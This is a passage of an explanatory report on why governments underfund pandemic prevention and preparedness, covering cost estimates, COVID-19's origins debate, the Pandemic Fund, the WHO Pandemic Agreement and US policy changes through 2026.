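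Real outbreaks fall between the two cases, since good hospitals and border checks help a country even if its neighbours have neither. But early containment depends heavily on where an outbreak starts. During the 2026 Bundibugyo epidemic in eastern DR Congo, responders had no test they could use in local communities, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (2026).

The public-good problem, in which each country waits for others to pay, explains inaction by small countries better than inaction by large, rich ones such as the United States. A country that would bear a fifth of a $500 billion yearly loss from pandemics could pay for the whole $4.5 billion programme proposed in 2016 and break even if that reduced its own losses by 4.5 percent. A country with a thousandth of the loss could never justify paying for the programme alone. Large countries' priorities also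 change. *Interventions to Reduce Risk for Pathogen Spillover and Early Disease Spread* argues that no country should carry the costs alone, and points out that American programmes against spillover depend on the priorities of whichever government is in office.

### Why prevention at source is harder still

Health ministries can buy vaccines and train disease investigators, but they usually do not control farms, forests or the wildlife trade. Preventing outbreaks at their source therefore requires cooperation from parts of government with other goals. An agriculture ministry mainly aims to raise farm output, and a forestry agency may earn money from logging.

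Divided budgets can block a project that would benefit the country as a whole. Suppose vaccinating cattle against a disease that people can catch costs $10 million and saves farmers $6 million and hospitals $8 million. The country gains $4 million, but neither the agriculture ministry nor the health ministry would recover its money if it paid alone. *A generalizable one health framework for the control of zoonotic diseases* warns that savings may not be apparent to any single sector, and recommends economic assessments that count all of them. Such assessments have found overall benefits from controlling rabies and brucellosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from livestock, but nobody can make one for a virus that has not yet emerged.

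The cost of prevention at source also falls on people who may get little of the benefit. A farmer who leaves a forest standing gives up land they could farm, while the lower pandemic risk is shared among eight billion people. Those who lose income this way can lobby against prevention, whereas laboratories and drug companies can lobby for preparedness because it brings them work.

*Ecology and economics for pandemic prevention* (Dobson, Pimm and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known estimate of the cost of prevention, $22 billion to $31 billion a year. *To prevent the next pandemic* (Science News, 2020) breaks down the higher figure. Ending China's trade in wild meat would cost $19.4 billion a year, and halving deforestation $9.6 billion. The other measures, which include monitoring the wildlife trade, detecting outbreaks early and reducing spillover from livestock, would together cost about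 $2.2 billion. More than 90 percent of the cost comes from the first two measures, which would most directly take away people's livelihoods.

Supporters often said that prevention would cost 2 percent as much as COVID-19. That figure matches ten years of spending at the lower annual estimate, or $220 billion, divided by $11.5 trillion in losses. The comparison favors prevention because it doesn't account for how many pandemics the money would prevent. A break-even calculation is more useful. *Infection threat shapes our social instincts* reports that the measures would pay for themselves if they reduced the chance of a pandemic in the next year by about a quarter. This is consistent with a starting chance of about 1 percent. The higher annual estimate, $31 billion, is 0.27 percent of $11.5 trillion, so the measures would break even if they lowered the chance from 1 percent to 0.73 percent.

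In *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics*, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) estimated a similar cost, about $20 billion a year, for better surveillance of spillover, better management of the wildlife trade and much less deforestation. They compared this with the average yearly harm from new animal viruses over the past century, rather than the cost of one pandemic, and concluded that prevention would cost less than a twentieth of the value of the lives lost each year. This comparison is fairer in principle because both numbers are yearly.

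*Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* disputes the estimated average of 3.3 million deaths a year because it depends mostly on the 1918 influenza, which happened before antibiotics and makes the total almost ten times larger. The paper also questions whether HIV, which spread unrecognised for decades, belongs in a list of outbreaks, and notes that the origin of COVID-19 is in dispute. If SARS-CoV-2 came from a laboratory, protecting forests would not have stopped it.

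Leaving out the 1918 pandemic altogether would also be a mistake, since the programme is meant to prevent rare, very deadly events. If the measures prevented one death in ten, they would cost about $60,000 per life saved with 1918 included and about $600,000 without it. The second figure is close to the average of $580,000 per death in the estimate of expected influenza losses, so the programme would only roughly break even before counting lost income.

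No one knows whether preventive measures would prevent one death in ten, or how much halving deforestation would lower the yearly chance of a pandemic. A ban on wild meat might also push some of the trade out of inspectors' sight. This uncertainty is a better argument for starting with the cheap measures than for doing nothing. Protecting forests has other benefits, such as storing carbon, so pandemic prevention doesn't have to justify the whole expense.

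Better data would do less to answer the objection about fairness. China's wildlife industry involved about 15 million people, so a loss of $19.4 billion a year would average roughly $1,300 per person. Some communities elsewhere rely on the wildlife trade to survive, and Mongabay's *What funds are needed to prevent another pandemic* (2020) stresses that their rights need protection. If they have to give up income for everyone's safety, richer countries ought to compensate them. Those countries would then face the public-good problem again when deciding who should pay.

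### One Health

One Health treats the health of people, animals and their environment as one policy problem. For example, doctors and vets share laboratory results, or ministries plan and pay for a rabies campaign together. In the cattle example, a joint budget would be enough for the vaccination to go ahead. One Health helps less when ministries have different goals, because a joint committee can't make a standing forest more valuable to a logger.

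Prevention at source has much more support than funding. In February 2026 the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts to help poorer countries prepare, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects, half of them labelled One Health, according to *The Crisis That Didn't Happen*. Even if all of this money had gone to prevention at source in a single year, it would have covered only about 2.5 percent of the $20 billion that Bernstein and colleagues proposed. Much of it probably went to other work, since *Prevention of zoonotic spillover* found that the fund, like the negotiations over a pandemic treaty, seemed to focus mainly on detecting and responding to human illness.

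The high cost of prevention does not fully explain why governments prefer to fund detection and response. WHO and the World Bank estimated that a global system for preparedness and response needed $31.1 billion a year, at least as much as the estimates for prevention at source. Duran-Fernandez, Bernal-Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Financing for pandemic preparedness and response measures*, caution that researchers cannot measure the shortfall accurately because preparedness and response have no formal definition. Still, the similar totals suggest that this preference depends more on who pays than on the total cost.

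At a meeting in Berlin in October 2026, the former prime minister of Iceland, Katrín Jakobsdóttir, said that the success of prevention "is measured by the crisis that never happened". Ministers can see which outbreaks a laboratory has detected, but they have no similar record of the outbreaks that protecting a forest has prevented.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues that the rarest catastrophes are especially likely to be neglected. In a "tragedy of the commons", people overuse something they share, such as a fishery, because each gets the whole benefit of taking more but bears only part of the damage. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the research centre CSER's summary of one of his lectures, explains that societies can learn from such damage and agree on rules. They have no such experience to learn from when a catastrophe happens once in centuries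 or only once ever.

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, gives three reasons for the neglect. First, people have no recent examples in mind. Second, they become numb to very large numbers of victims, so a million deaths do not feel a thousand times worse than a thousand. Third, the threat of punishment or lawsuits does little to deter carelessness, because after a great enough disaster the courts might not function and nobody could pay for the damage. He expects experts to worry more than the public about such dangers, whereas the public often worries more than experts about dramatic risks it has experienced. He considers people's inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty about the risk, the best reason for acting early.

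The Malawi experiment gives his argument some support, because people there became more willing to reward preparedness after seeing it work several times. Voters cannot see this repeatedly with a disaster that comes once a century. The surveys are a poor test of his claim about experts and the public, because Gilens and colleagues questioned people who had just lived through a pandemic.

Governments also neglect common disasters. Damaging storms and floods are common in the United States, yet voters there did not reward preparedness. Ministries disagree over who should pay even when a disease is not rare, as with rabies and brucellosis. In Healy and Malhotra's data, federal preparedness spending equalled about 1.2 percent of the yearly damage from natural disasters. Donors' spending on all cross-border health work in 2017 equalled a similar share of expected pandemic losses, 1.4 percent.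 Only part of that money was for preparedness, so pandemics may well have been more neglected than natural disasters. The two figures cover different payers and different kinds of harm, which makes the comparison too rough to establish Wiener's ranking, but the federal figure shows how little a government may spend on preparing for disasters that happen every year.

Wiener also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely. If a ban on wild meat led people to eat more chicken and pork, for example, it might lower the risk of a new coronavirus but raise the risk of a new influenza.

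## What COVID-19 drew attention to

Warnings had not persuaded governments to spend much on prevention, but a disaster sometimes changes policy within months. Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event. In the best-known definition, published by Thomas Birkland in 1997, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It causes harm or shows that harm is possible, and the harm falls mainly on one area or group. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, compared COVID-19 with each part of this definition.

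| Part of the definition | Did COVID-19 fit? |
|---|---|
| Relatively rare | Yes |
| Sudden | No, because American officials had weeks of notice |
| Harmful, or revealing possible harm | Yes |
| Concentrated in one area or group | No, although some groups suffered much more than others |
| Known to policymakers and the public together | No, because officials knew first |

Some of these answers are debatable. China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and the United States did not find the virus spreading in its own communities until late February. The threat developed slowly compared with an earthquake, though people in Wuhan had far less warning. Officials learned of the outbreak only days before newspaper readers did. The CDC activated its emergency structure on 7 January, a day after the *New York Times* first reported the illness. People differed more in how seriously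 they took the outbreak than in when they learned of it. In February, President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadly, while playing down the danger in public.

The pandemic's length is a bigger problem for the theory. Birkland had studied events such as oil spills and earthquakes, which are usually over before legislators debate what to change. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed a law the next year on preventing and cleaning up spills. With COVID-19, Congress had to legislate during the disaster. It passed 11 laws about the pandemic between March and August 2020, and DeLeo and colleagues found that none was aimed at preventing a similar crisis. The laws funded things like testing, hospital care, unemployment benefits and loans to small businesses. Members of Congress were also working remotely for much of that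 time, which gave them fewer chances to hold hearings or exchange ideas.

DeLeo and colleagues suggest classifying outbreaks by how quickly cases accumulate and how long the event lasts. SARS was fast and short, much like a natural disaster. H5N1 bird flu was slow and long, which gave officials time to prepare for something worse. COVID-19 was fast and long, so relief took up most of the attention that might have gone to reform. DeLeo and colleagues expected Congress to turn to reform once the pandemic receded, and in December 2022 it did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness.

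### The size of the surge

DeLeo and colleagues also counted *New York Times* stories about new diseases from 1995 to mid-August 2020 and compared them with worldwide case numbers. They estimated that an extra 1.7 million COVID-19 cases in a quarter increased the number of stories by more than 300 percent. An extra 1,500 cases in the 2014 Ebola epidemic increased it by 39 percent, and an extra 685 SARS cases by 32 percent. The COVID-19 figure is unreliable. It rests on about nine months of data, and because the statistical model uses logarithms, the published coefficient would normally mean about 30 times as many stories, not the roughly four times that a 300 percent increase implies.

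Case numbers alone did not determine attention, since each case of SARS or Ebola had a much larger effect than each case of COVID-19. In Congress, even eight extra human cases of H5N1 were associated with 32 percent more mentions of new diseases in the official record of debates. Members were presumably worried about what the virus might become.

Public concern rose just as sharply. When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, 13 percent named the coronavirus in March 2020 and 45 percent did in April.

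Scientists published far more about COVID-19 than they had about any earlier outbreak. John Ioannidis and his colleagues found 210,183 publications about it by August 2021, with 720,801 different authors. Zhang and colleagues had found 32,167 publications about four earlier diseases over 20 years. The two teams used different counting methods, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Specialists in all 174 scientific fields that Ioannidis examined published on COVID-19.

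Public funding increased even more. The first American emergency law, signed on 6 March 2020, provided $8.3 billion, almost nine times the combined 2019 budgets of the two main grant programmes for state and hospital preparedness. Three weeks later, the CARES Act authorised about $2 trillion, mostly to protect people and businesses from the economic effects of the pandemic.

### Covidization

In 2020 Madhukar Pai, a tuberculosis researcher at McGill University in Canada, warned of the "covidization" of research. He meant that funders, journals and scientists from unrelated fields were turning to COVID-19 at once. He worried that people without the right expertise would do poor work, and that other diseases would lose money and researchers.

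Massimo Riccaboni and Luca Verginer tested part of this in 2022 using 3.6 million biomedical papers. Output on topics closely related to COVID-19 rose 6.5-fold, while output on unrelated topics fell 10 to 12 percent below the expected level. Publications from clinical trials fell by 24 percent. Grants also moved away from unrelated topics, which supports Pai's warning. But universities had closed their laboratories and many patients were avoiding hospitals, so some unrelated research would have stopped even if every scientist had wanted to continue it.

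Foreign aid changed less. Between 2018–19 and 2020–21, aid for malaria fell by 3.5 percent and aid for reproductive and maternal health by 7.5 percent, while total health aid rose, according to estimates published by the online magazine Think Global Health. Donors therefore mostly added money for COVID-19 instead of taking it from other diseases, although even a small cut in malaria aid matters because the disease is so deadly.

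Medical care suffered more than aid budgets did. According to WHO, the number of people newly diagnosed with tuberculosis fell from 7.1 million in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2020. Diagnoses fell because clinics had moved staff and equipment to COVID-19 and lockdowns kept patients at home, not because the disease had become rarer.

### Response, preparedness and prevention

Most of the new money paid for response measures such as vaccines, hospital treatment and help for people who could not work. The largest international effort, the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator, raised $24 billion for vaccines, tests, treatments and other supplies. *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (Ndembi, Dereje and colleagues, 2024) reports that donors had pledged only $1.9 billion to the Pandemic Fund for preparedness by May 2023, which is about $1 for every $13 the Accelerator raised.

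Donors had given little to pandemic preparedness before COVID-19. Think Global Health estimated that they gave $6.5 billion from 1990 to 2021, less than one cent of each dollar of health aid. Brookings counted roughly $7 billion a year, but for a much broader category that included all health work benefiting many countries at once. The Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator raised almost four times the 1990–2021 preparedness total in under three years.

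It was reasonable to spend most of this money on the response, because people were dying and vaccines could save them. But the response was still late and unequal. Low-income countries gave their first vaccinations more than 100 days after rich ones. Advance agreements to share vaccines might have shortened that delay.

Countries wanted to prepare for pandemics once funding was available. They asked the Pandemic Fund for more than $7 billion in its first round, and it awarded $338 million to projects in 37 countries. African governments also turned a temporary COVID-19 fund into a permanent one for epidemics. In the United States, the Biden administration proposed a $65 billion preparedness plan in September 2021, about 3 percent of the cost of the CARES Act, but Congress did not fund it.

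Nobody can calculate the exact worldwide shares of spending on response, preparedness and prevention. Chawla and Schmunis (2024), in *Estimating country-level spending on pandemic preparedness*, explain that most governments have no budget category for preparedness. Records are worse for animal health. The most comprehensive estimate they found of the cost of preventing animal disease came from a 2009 study of nine countries.

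Judging by the available figures, prevention at source seems to have received very little money. The American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 cost about $1.9 trillion. It gave the agriculture department $300 million, about 0.016 percent of the total, to look for the virus in animals, which is surveillance rather than prevention.

### The wildlife trade

China took the most important early step towards preventing outbreaks at their source. It suspended the trade in wild animals in January 2020, and on 24 February its legislature banned people from eating most wild land animals, including those bred on farms. A survey had recorded 38 species of live animals on sale in Wuhan's markets between May 2017 and November 2019. Several of them, including raccoon dogs and masked palm civets, can catch SARS-CoV-2.

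The ban lasted longer than China's previous one. Officials stopped the sale of wild animals during the 2003 SARS outbreak, but that August they allowed trade in 54 species again, including civets. This time, some provinces paid farmers to give up their animals. In December 2022, the legislature revised the wildlife protection law and kept the ban on eating wild land animals.

But the ban covered only animals used for food. People could still get permission to use wild animals for medicine, research or display, and in May 2020 the government listed raccoon dogs, foxes and mink as livestock that farmers could raise for fur. A virus can spread through a crowded fur farm as easily as through a farm that supplies restaurants. The ban probably reduced the number of live animals in city markets, where they came into contact with the most people, but it did not end the farming of species that can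 carry coronaviruses.

European governments faced a similar choice about mink, which caught the virus from farm workers and passed it back to people. Denmark ordered the killing of about 17 million mink in November 2020, then allowed farming to resume in 2023. Ending the industry was easier in the Netherlands, where the government had already planned to close mink farms by 2024 and brought the date forward to early 2021.

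In April 2021, WHO and the international agencies for animal health and the environment asked all countries to suspend the sale of live wild mammals caught for food markets, but their advice was not binding. By then, many people were discussing a different possible source of the pandemic.

### From markets to laboratories

In March 2020, 43 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the virus had most likely come about naturally, and 29 percent that someone had made it in a laboratory. Three years later, 66 percent told the polling company YouGov that it had definitely or probably come from a laboratory in China. The questions differed, so the polls do not measure the change exactly, but the laboratory explanation had clearly become much more popular.

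Many scientists at first dismissed a laboratory origin as a conspiracy theory. In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that a laboratory accident and natural spread from animals were both still possible and deserved a proper investigation. Later that month, President Joe Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to review the virus's origin. Officials and journalists then spent more time on the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses, and on who had paid for its work.

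The fullest official review of the science is WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), written by outside experts. Much of the evidence for natural spillover concerns the Huanan market in Wuhan. Of the early patients with known histories, 33 percent had a link to that market, 23 percent to another market and 45 percent to none. Even those without a known link to Huanan tended to live near it. This could mean the outbreak began at the market, but doctors may also have found more cases nearby because they were looking there.

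Investigators found traces of the virus in 73 of 923 samples from the market's surfaces, drains and equipment. Some stalls with the virus also had genetic material from raccoon dogs and other animals that can catch it. WHO's experts considered this the most compelling evidence for spillover from animals. The genetic material shows that the animals had been there, but not that they were infected, since a sick shopper could have left the virus at the same stall.

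The experts also found support for the view that two slightly different forms of the virus entered people separately, although other scientists think there was only one introduction. Several infected animals in a market could explain two introductions more easily than one laboratory accident could.

No one has found an infected animal that could have started the outbreak. All samples from 457 animals in and around the market tested negative, but officials had closed the market on 1 January 2020, and many of the animals most likely to carry the virus had probably gone by the time of sampling. Later searches were also limited. One study of 1,941 wild animals included only 95 raccoon dogs. If 1 percent of raccoon dogs had carried the virus, there would still be a 38 percent chance (0.99^95) of all 95 testing negative.

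The main argument for a laboratory-related origin is that the outbreak started in a city with a leading centre for research on such viruses, far from where their closest known relatives live in bats. Traders could also have brought the virus over that distance, because farms in Yunnan, where related viruses occur, supplied the market. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a page on its website, adds other arguments:

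- The virus has a biological feature that does not occur in nature.
- All human cases came from a single introduction.
- The Wuhan institute did risky experiments without adequate safety measures.
- Some of its researchers had COVID-like symptoms in the autumn of 2019.
- Evidence of a natural origin should have appeared by now.

The first argument for a laboratory origin concerns a part of the virus that helps it enter human cells. WHO's experts point out that similar features occur in natural coronaviruses and could have arisen through evolution, although this does not rule out human involvement. Nobody has published proof that the sick researchers had COVID-19. US intelligence agencies reported in 2023 that they had found no direct evidence that an accident occurred at a Wuhan laboratory, or that any laboratory there had the virus before the pandemic. The concern about laboratory safety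 is more substantial, but poor safety only makes an accident more likely and does not show that one happened.

Missing information weakens both cases. According to WHO (2025), China has not shared with it hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan, or the laboratories' safety and staff health records. An infected animal or an infected researcher could therefore have gone unrecorded. The explanations also overlap. A scientist could have caught a natural virus while collecting samples from bats, and WHO's experts would count that infection as a research-related accident.

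### The official assessments

WHO's experts concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured natural spillover, but they could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. They found no scientific evidence of deliberate manipulation. WHO's Director-General said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table". The group was not fully united, since three members asked not to be named as authors and a fourth resigned that month. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) reports criticism that the assessment added almost nothing new.

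American agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. The CIA was undecided in 2023 but had moved towards a research-related origin by January 2025, according to *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has pressed for the release of such records.

| Who | Date | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four other US agencies | 2023 | Natural exposure to an infected animal more likely |
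| FBI | 2023 | Laboratory-related, moderate confidence |
| US Department of Energy | 2023 | Laboratory-related, low confidence |
| CIA | January 2025 | Research-related more likely, low confidence |
| French National Academy of Medicine | April 2025 | No firm conclusion |
| Chinese government | April 2025 | Virus reached China on refrigerated goods from abroad |
| WHO's expert group | June 2025 | Natural spillover best supported; laboratory accident not ruled out |

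"Low confidence" means that an agency considers its information weak or incomplete, so these judgements can change without a decisive discovery. WHO asked for the data behind the American assessments but did not get it. WHO's experts had already found no evidence for the Chinese government's explanation.

In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US Director of National Intelligence, released more records. Her office's announcement, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, presents a laboratory leak as fact. It also accuses Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute, of manipulating intelligence assessments and lying to Congress. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, replied that Fauci's job made his involvement predictable. Notes from a June 2021 briefing record Fauci's worry that China's rapid cleaning of the market could have destroyed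 evidence. Fauci also asked about the Wuhan institute's research and recommended scientists to consult. A later email shows that analysts treated these recommendations with caution.

The declassified COVID-19 records included a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre. It found that the conditions for an accidental release had existed in Wuhan, but gave equal weight to natural and laboratory origins, according to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*. The argument about the virus's origin resumed in July 2026 after the release of Fauci's pandemic diaries, according to Carlson's *Animal spillover?* (2026).

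### Virus hunting and research rules

Suspicion of laboratories soon affected research on animal viruses. In April 2020 the US National Institutes of Health cancelled a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation that had studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan institute. In 2023 the US government barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five.

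In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development launched DEEP VZN, a $125 million successor to the virus survey PREDICT. It was meant to find thousands of unknown viruses in animals over five years. Critics warned that field workers might infect themselves, and that identifying the most dangerous viruses could help someone who wanted to cause a pandemic. The agency ended the programme in 2023.

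American officials had debated risky virus experiments long before COVID-19 and had paused funding for some of them from 2014 to 2017. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy on reviewing such research, to take effect a year later. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it with a stricter one and to stop funding dangerous experiments in China and other countries without adequate oversight.

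These measures could reduce the risk of a laboratory accident, but not the risk from wildlife markets or farms. In an article republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, virologists who had argued for a natural origin in 2020 complained that conspiracy theories were making it harder to prevent the next pandemic. They had their own reputations to defend, and a laboratory accident is not a conspiracy theory if WHO's experts cannot rule it out. Their worry about prevention is still reasonable, because the dispute drew attention to laboratories and away from animals.

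Governments could act before settling whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. Even a 20 percent chance of a laboratory accident would be a good reason to want safer laboratories. If the chance were 80 percent, SARS, MERS and Ebola would still be reasons to reduce contact with infected animals.

### Partisan division

Americans also disagreed about how dangerous the virus was. In March 2020, 59 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans told Pew that it was a major threat to the health of the US population. By July the figures had risen to 85 and 46 percent, widening the gap between the parties from 26 to 39 points.

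Geography may explain some of the gap in March, because the first wave hit large, mostly Democratic cities hardest, but it does not explain the July gap well, because infections were then rising quickly in Texas and Florida. By then, party leaders were giving their supporters very different accounts of the danger, and people could choose news that matched their views. The theory of focusing events contains little about how people can draw opposite conclusions from an event, even one that dominates the news for months.

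Beliefs about the virus's origin followed party lines less closely. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 85 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of Democrats thought it had come from a Chinese laboratory.

The partisan division extended to vaccination. By September 2021, 90 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans had received at least one dose of a vaccine, according to the health research organisation KFF. Jacob Wallace and his colleagues found that among registered voters in Ohio and Florida, the rate of excess deaths (those above the number normally expected) was 43 percent higher for Republicans than for Democrats once every adult could get a vaccine. The researchers did not know which individuals had been vaccinated, but the difference was largest in counties with lower vaccination rates.

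Comparisons between countries also suggest that public trust mattered. Think Global Health reports that infections and vaccine uptake were more closely related to trust in government than to traditional measures of preparedness, such as health-care capacity. A country with good laboratories and enough vaccine may therefore still do badly if much of its population does not trust the government.

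## How much of the attention lasted to 2026

American interest in COVID-19 had mostly faded by the time WHO ended the emergency in May 2023. In the Pew Research Center's annual January surveys, the share of Americans who said the coronavirus outbreak should be a top priority for the president and Congress fell from 78 percent in 2021 to 60 percent in 2022 and 26 percent in 2023. Much of the fall was reasonable, because vaccines and earlier infections had made the disease far less deadly. The question was also only about COVID-19, so the fall is weak evidence of how concerned people were about the next disease.

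Answers to Pew's question about infectious disease in general hardly changed between 2022 and 2025. In the median country, 61 percent of people called the spread of infectious diseases a major threat in 2022, and about 60 percent did in 2025. The comparison is rough because the first survey covered 19 countries and the second covered 25. Disease ranked last of the five threats in the 2025 survey, behind terrorism and false information online. People can also call something a threat in a survey without having to do anything about it.

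The World Economic Forum surveys experts and leaders about global risks every year. Infectious disease ranked tenth for impact in its January 2020 report and first in 2021. In 2022 it ranked sixth among the most severe risks of the next ten years, and from 2023 to 2026 it was outside the top ten. But the forum changed its question in 2022 and again in 2023, so only the rankings since 2023 are consistently comparable, and most of the fall happened before then.

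Budgets show a sharper loss of attention than the polls do. American grants to state and local health departments for preparedness rose from $675 million in 2019 to $735 million in 2023, but prices rose by 19 percent over those years, so the grants bought about 9 percent less after the pandemic than before it. Health aid from all donors fell from about $80 billion in 2021 to $39 billion in 2025, according to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. COVID-19 had inflated the 2021 figure, but the 2025 figure was still the lowest in about 15 years. Downs had expected effort to stay above its old level after an alarm passed, which did not happen with health aid.

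### The Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Fund is the main new source of international money for preparedness. It awarded $338 million in 2023, $547 million in 2024 and $499.6 million in February 2026, a total of nearly $1.4 billion. No comparable fund existed before COVID-19, since the World Bank's earlier facility mostly paid for responses to outbreaks.

The fund estimated that its first $885 million in grants had drawn in another $6 billion from recipient governments, development banks and others. That probably overstates its effect, because a government can list the cost of a laboratory it was going to build anyway as co-financing. Nobody knows how much of the $6 billion would have been spent anyway.

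In 2024 the Pandemic Fund asked donors for another $2 billion. By the end of October they had pledged just under $1 billion, including up to $667 million from the Biden administration that depended on approval by Congress. In January 2025 President Trump began cutting foreign aid. UN member states put the yearly gap in preparedness funding at $15 billion. The fund's grants from 2023 to 2026 average about $350 million a year, or 2.3 percent of that gap.

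Poorer countries may have to borrow more of the money for preparedness in future. Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes* that experts expect development banks to become the main outside funders of national health systems. Loans are a poor way to fund preparedness because a country that borrows to build a disease laboratory repays the whole cost, even though the laboratory also helps protect its neighbours.

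### New rules and an unfinished treaty

WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments created the "pandemic emergency", a level of alarm above a PHEIC, and require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, but they bind most other countries regardless of public attention.

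The Pandemic Agreement is much less secure. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted it in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. But no country can sign it until member states finish an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), and 60 countries must then ratify it before it takes effect. Countries that join promise to plan for prevention, including where people and animals come into contact, and to help spread vaccine and drug manufacturing more widely. The agreement gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination.

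Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and the genetic sequence, which companies could use to develop tests, drugs and vaccines. In return, during a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20 percent of their output as they produced it, at least half of it free and the rest at an affordable price. WHO would distribute this share according to need.

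Indonesia's experience shows why poorer countries want this in writing. In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might be unable to afford. WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 by creating a sharing system, but that system covers only influenza viruses with pandemic potential.

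A country has most of its bargaining power before it shares a virus, so many developing countries want companies to register and accept binding contracts before receiving samples or sequences. Governments of countries with large drug industries worry that such conditions would slow research and drive companies away. They have a case, since designers started work on COVID-19 vaccines within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's sequence in January 2020. Developing countries can reply that they did not get the vaccines quickly, even though the research was fast.

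allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* (2026) describes a standoff between developing countries on one side and some rich European countries and the United States on the other. Negotiators missed their first deadline of May 2026. In November they promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

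The United States has meanwhile negotiated separately with African governments. Titanji writes in *The Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Emergency and the erosion of global health security* (2026) that these agreements tie health aid to mineral deals and the handover of pathogen data. Supporters call the agreements genuine partnerships. The agreements also weaken the annex, because a government that can get samples through its own deals has less reason to accept common terms.

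### What the United States ended

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Argentina completed its own withdrawal in March 2026. WHO lost its largest national donor and cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. But the remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory fees by 20 percent. The increase may outlast the crisis that caused it, because WHO can spend these fees on routine work, which it cannot do with most donations.

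The administration also dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had paid for disease surveillance in many poor countries. It said it wanted to eliminate waste and concentrate on national interests. Mirugwe (2026), in *The cost of blind spots*, reports that the administration ended about 83 percent of the agency's programmes. STRIDES, one of USAID's main projects for detecting disease abroad, had been an investment of about $245 million.

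The United States cut preparedness at home too. By mid-2025 the White House preparedness office that Congress had created in 2022 had almost no staff, although the law was still in force. In August the health department began closing 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for making part of a virus, so it suited the plan of starting work on Disease X from a genetic sequence alone. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said these vaccines did not protect well against infections of the upper airway. The COVID-19 vaccines did protect much better against severe illness than against infection, but preventing severe illness is most of what a pandemic vaccine needs to do.

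Critics of the old system had some good arguments. Titanji accepts that WHO needed reform, that no single country should provide so much of its budget, and that decades of aid had often left health systems dependent on donors. Mirugwe cites a review that found that fewer than four in five donor-funded health programmes in Africa continued after their original funding ended. These are reasons to hand programmes over gradually, so that someone else has time to start paying for them, but the programmes were stopped within months.

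### The UN declaration

Governments met at the United Nations on 25 September 2026 to approve a declaration on pandemics by consensus, but the United States and a few other countries objected. On 12 October the General Assembly adopted the text by 153 votes to three, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstaining. Three years earlier, the Assembly had adopted a similar declaration without a vote.

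Hardly any of the reported dispute over the UN declaration concerned viruses. *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the American delegate objected to passages on sexual and reproductive health, frequent use of the word "equity", and references to agreements that the United States had not joined. European Union countries voted in favour but distanced themselves from passages on sharing technology and relaxing patent rules during a crisis.

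The declaration is not binding. In its 64 clauses, states recognise that the world is unprepared, acknowledge the $15 billion yearly gap, and call for better-coordinated funding and more local production of vaccines, drugs and tests. They also promise universal access to sexual and reproductive health care by 2030, but no state promises a specific sum for preparedness. An alliance of campaign groups welcomed the vote but complained that the text had few measurable commitments or deadlines.

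The same alliance had found more specific gaps in the July draft, which Health Policy Watch published in *Here is the ‘Final Text’ of UN Political Declaration on Pandemics*. The draft endorsed One Health to prevent spillover, but included no commitment to strengthen the veterinary and environmental health services that would have to do much of this prevention. It also gave the UN Secretary-General almost five years to report on progress, while the alliance wanted three.

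### Bird flu in American cattle

The United States had prepared for influenza more than for any other pandemic threat, so H5N1 bird flu in dairy cows was a fairly easy test of what the country had learned. Laboratories confirmed the virus in cows in Texas and Kansas on 25 March 2024. Its genes suggested that it had passed from birds to cows late in 2023, so it had probably spread among cattle for about four months before anyone identified it.

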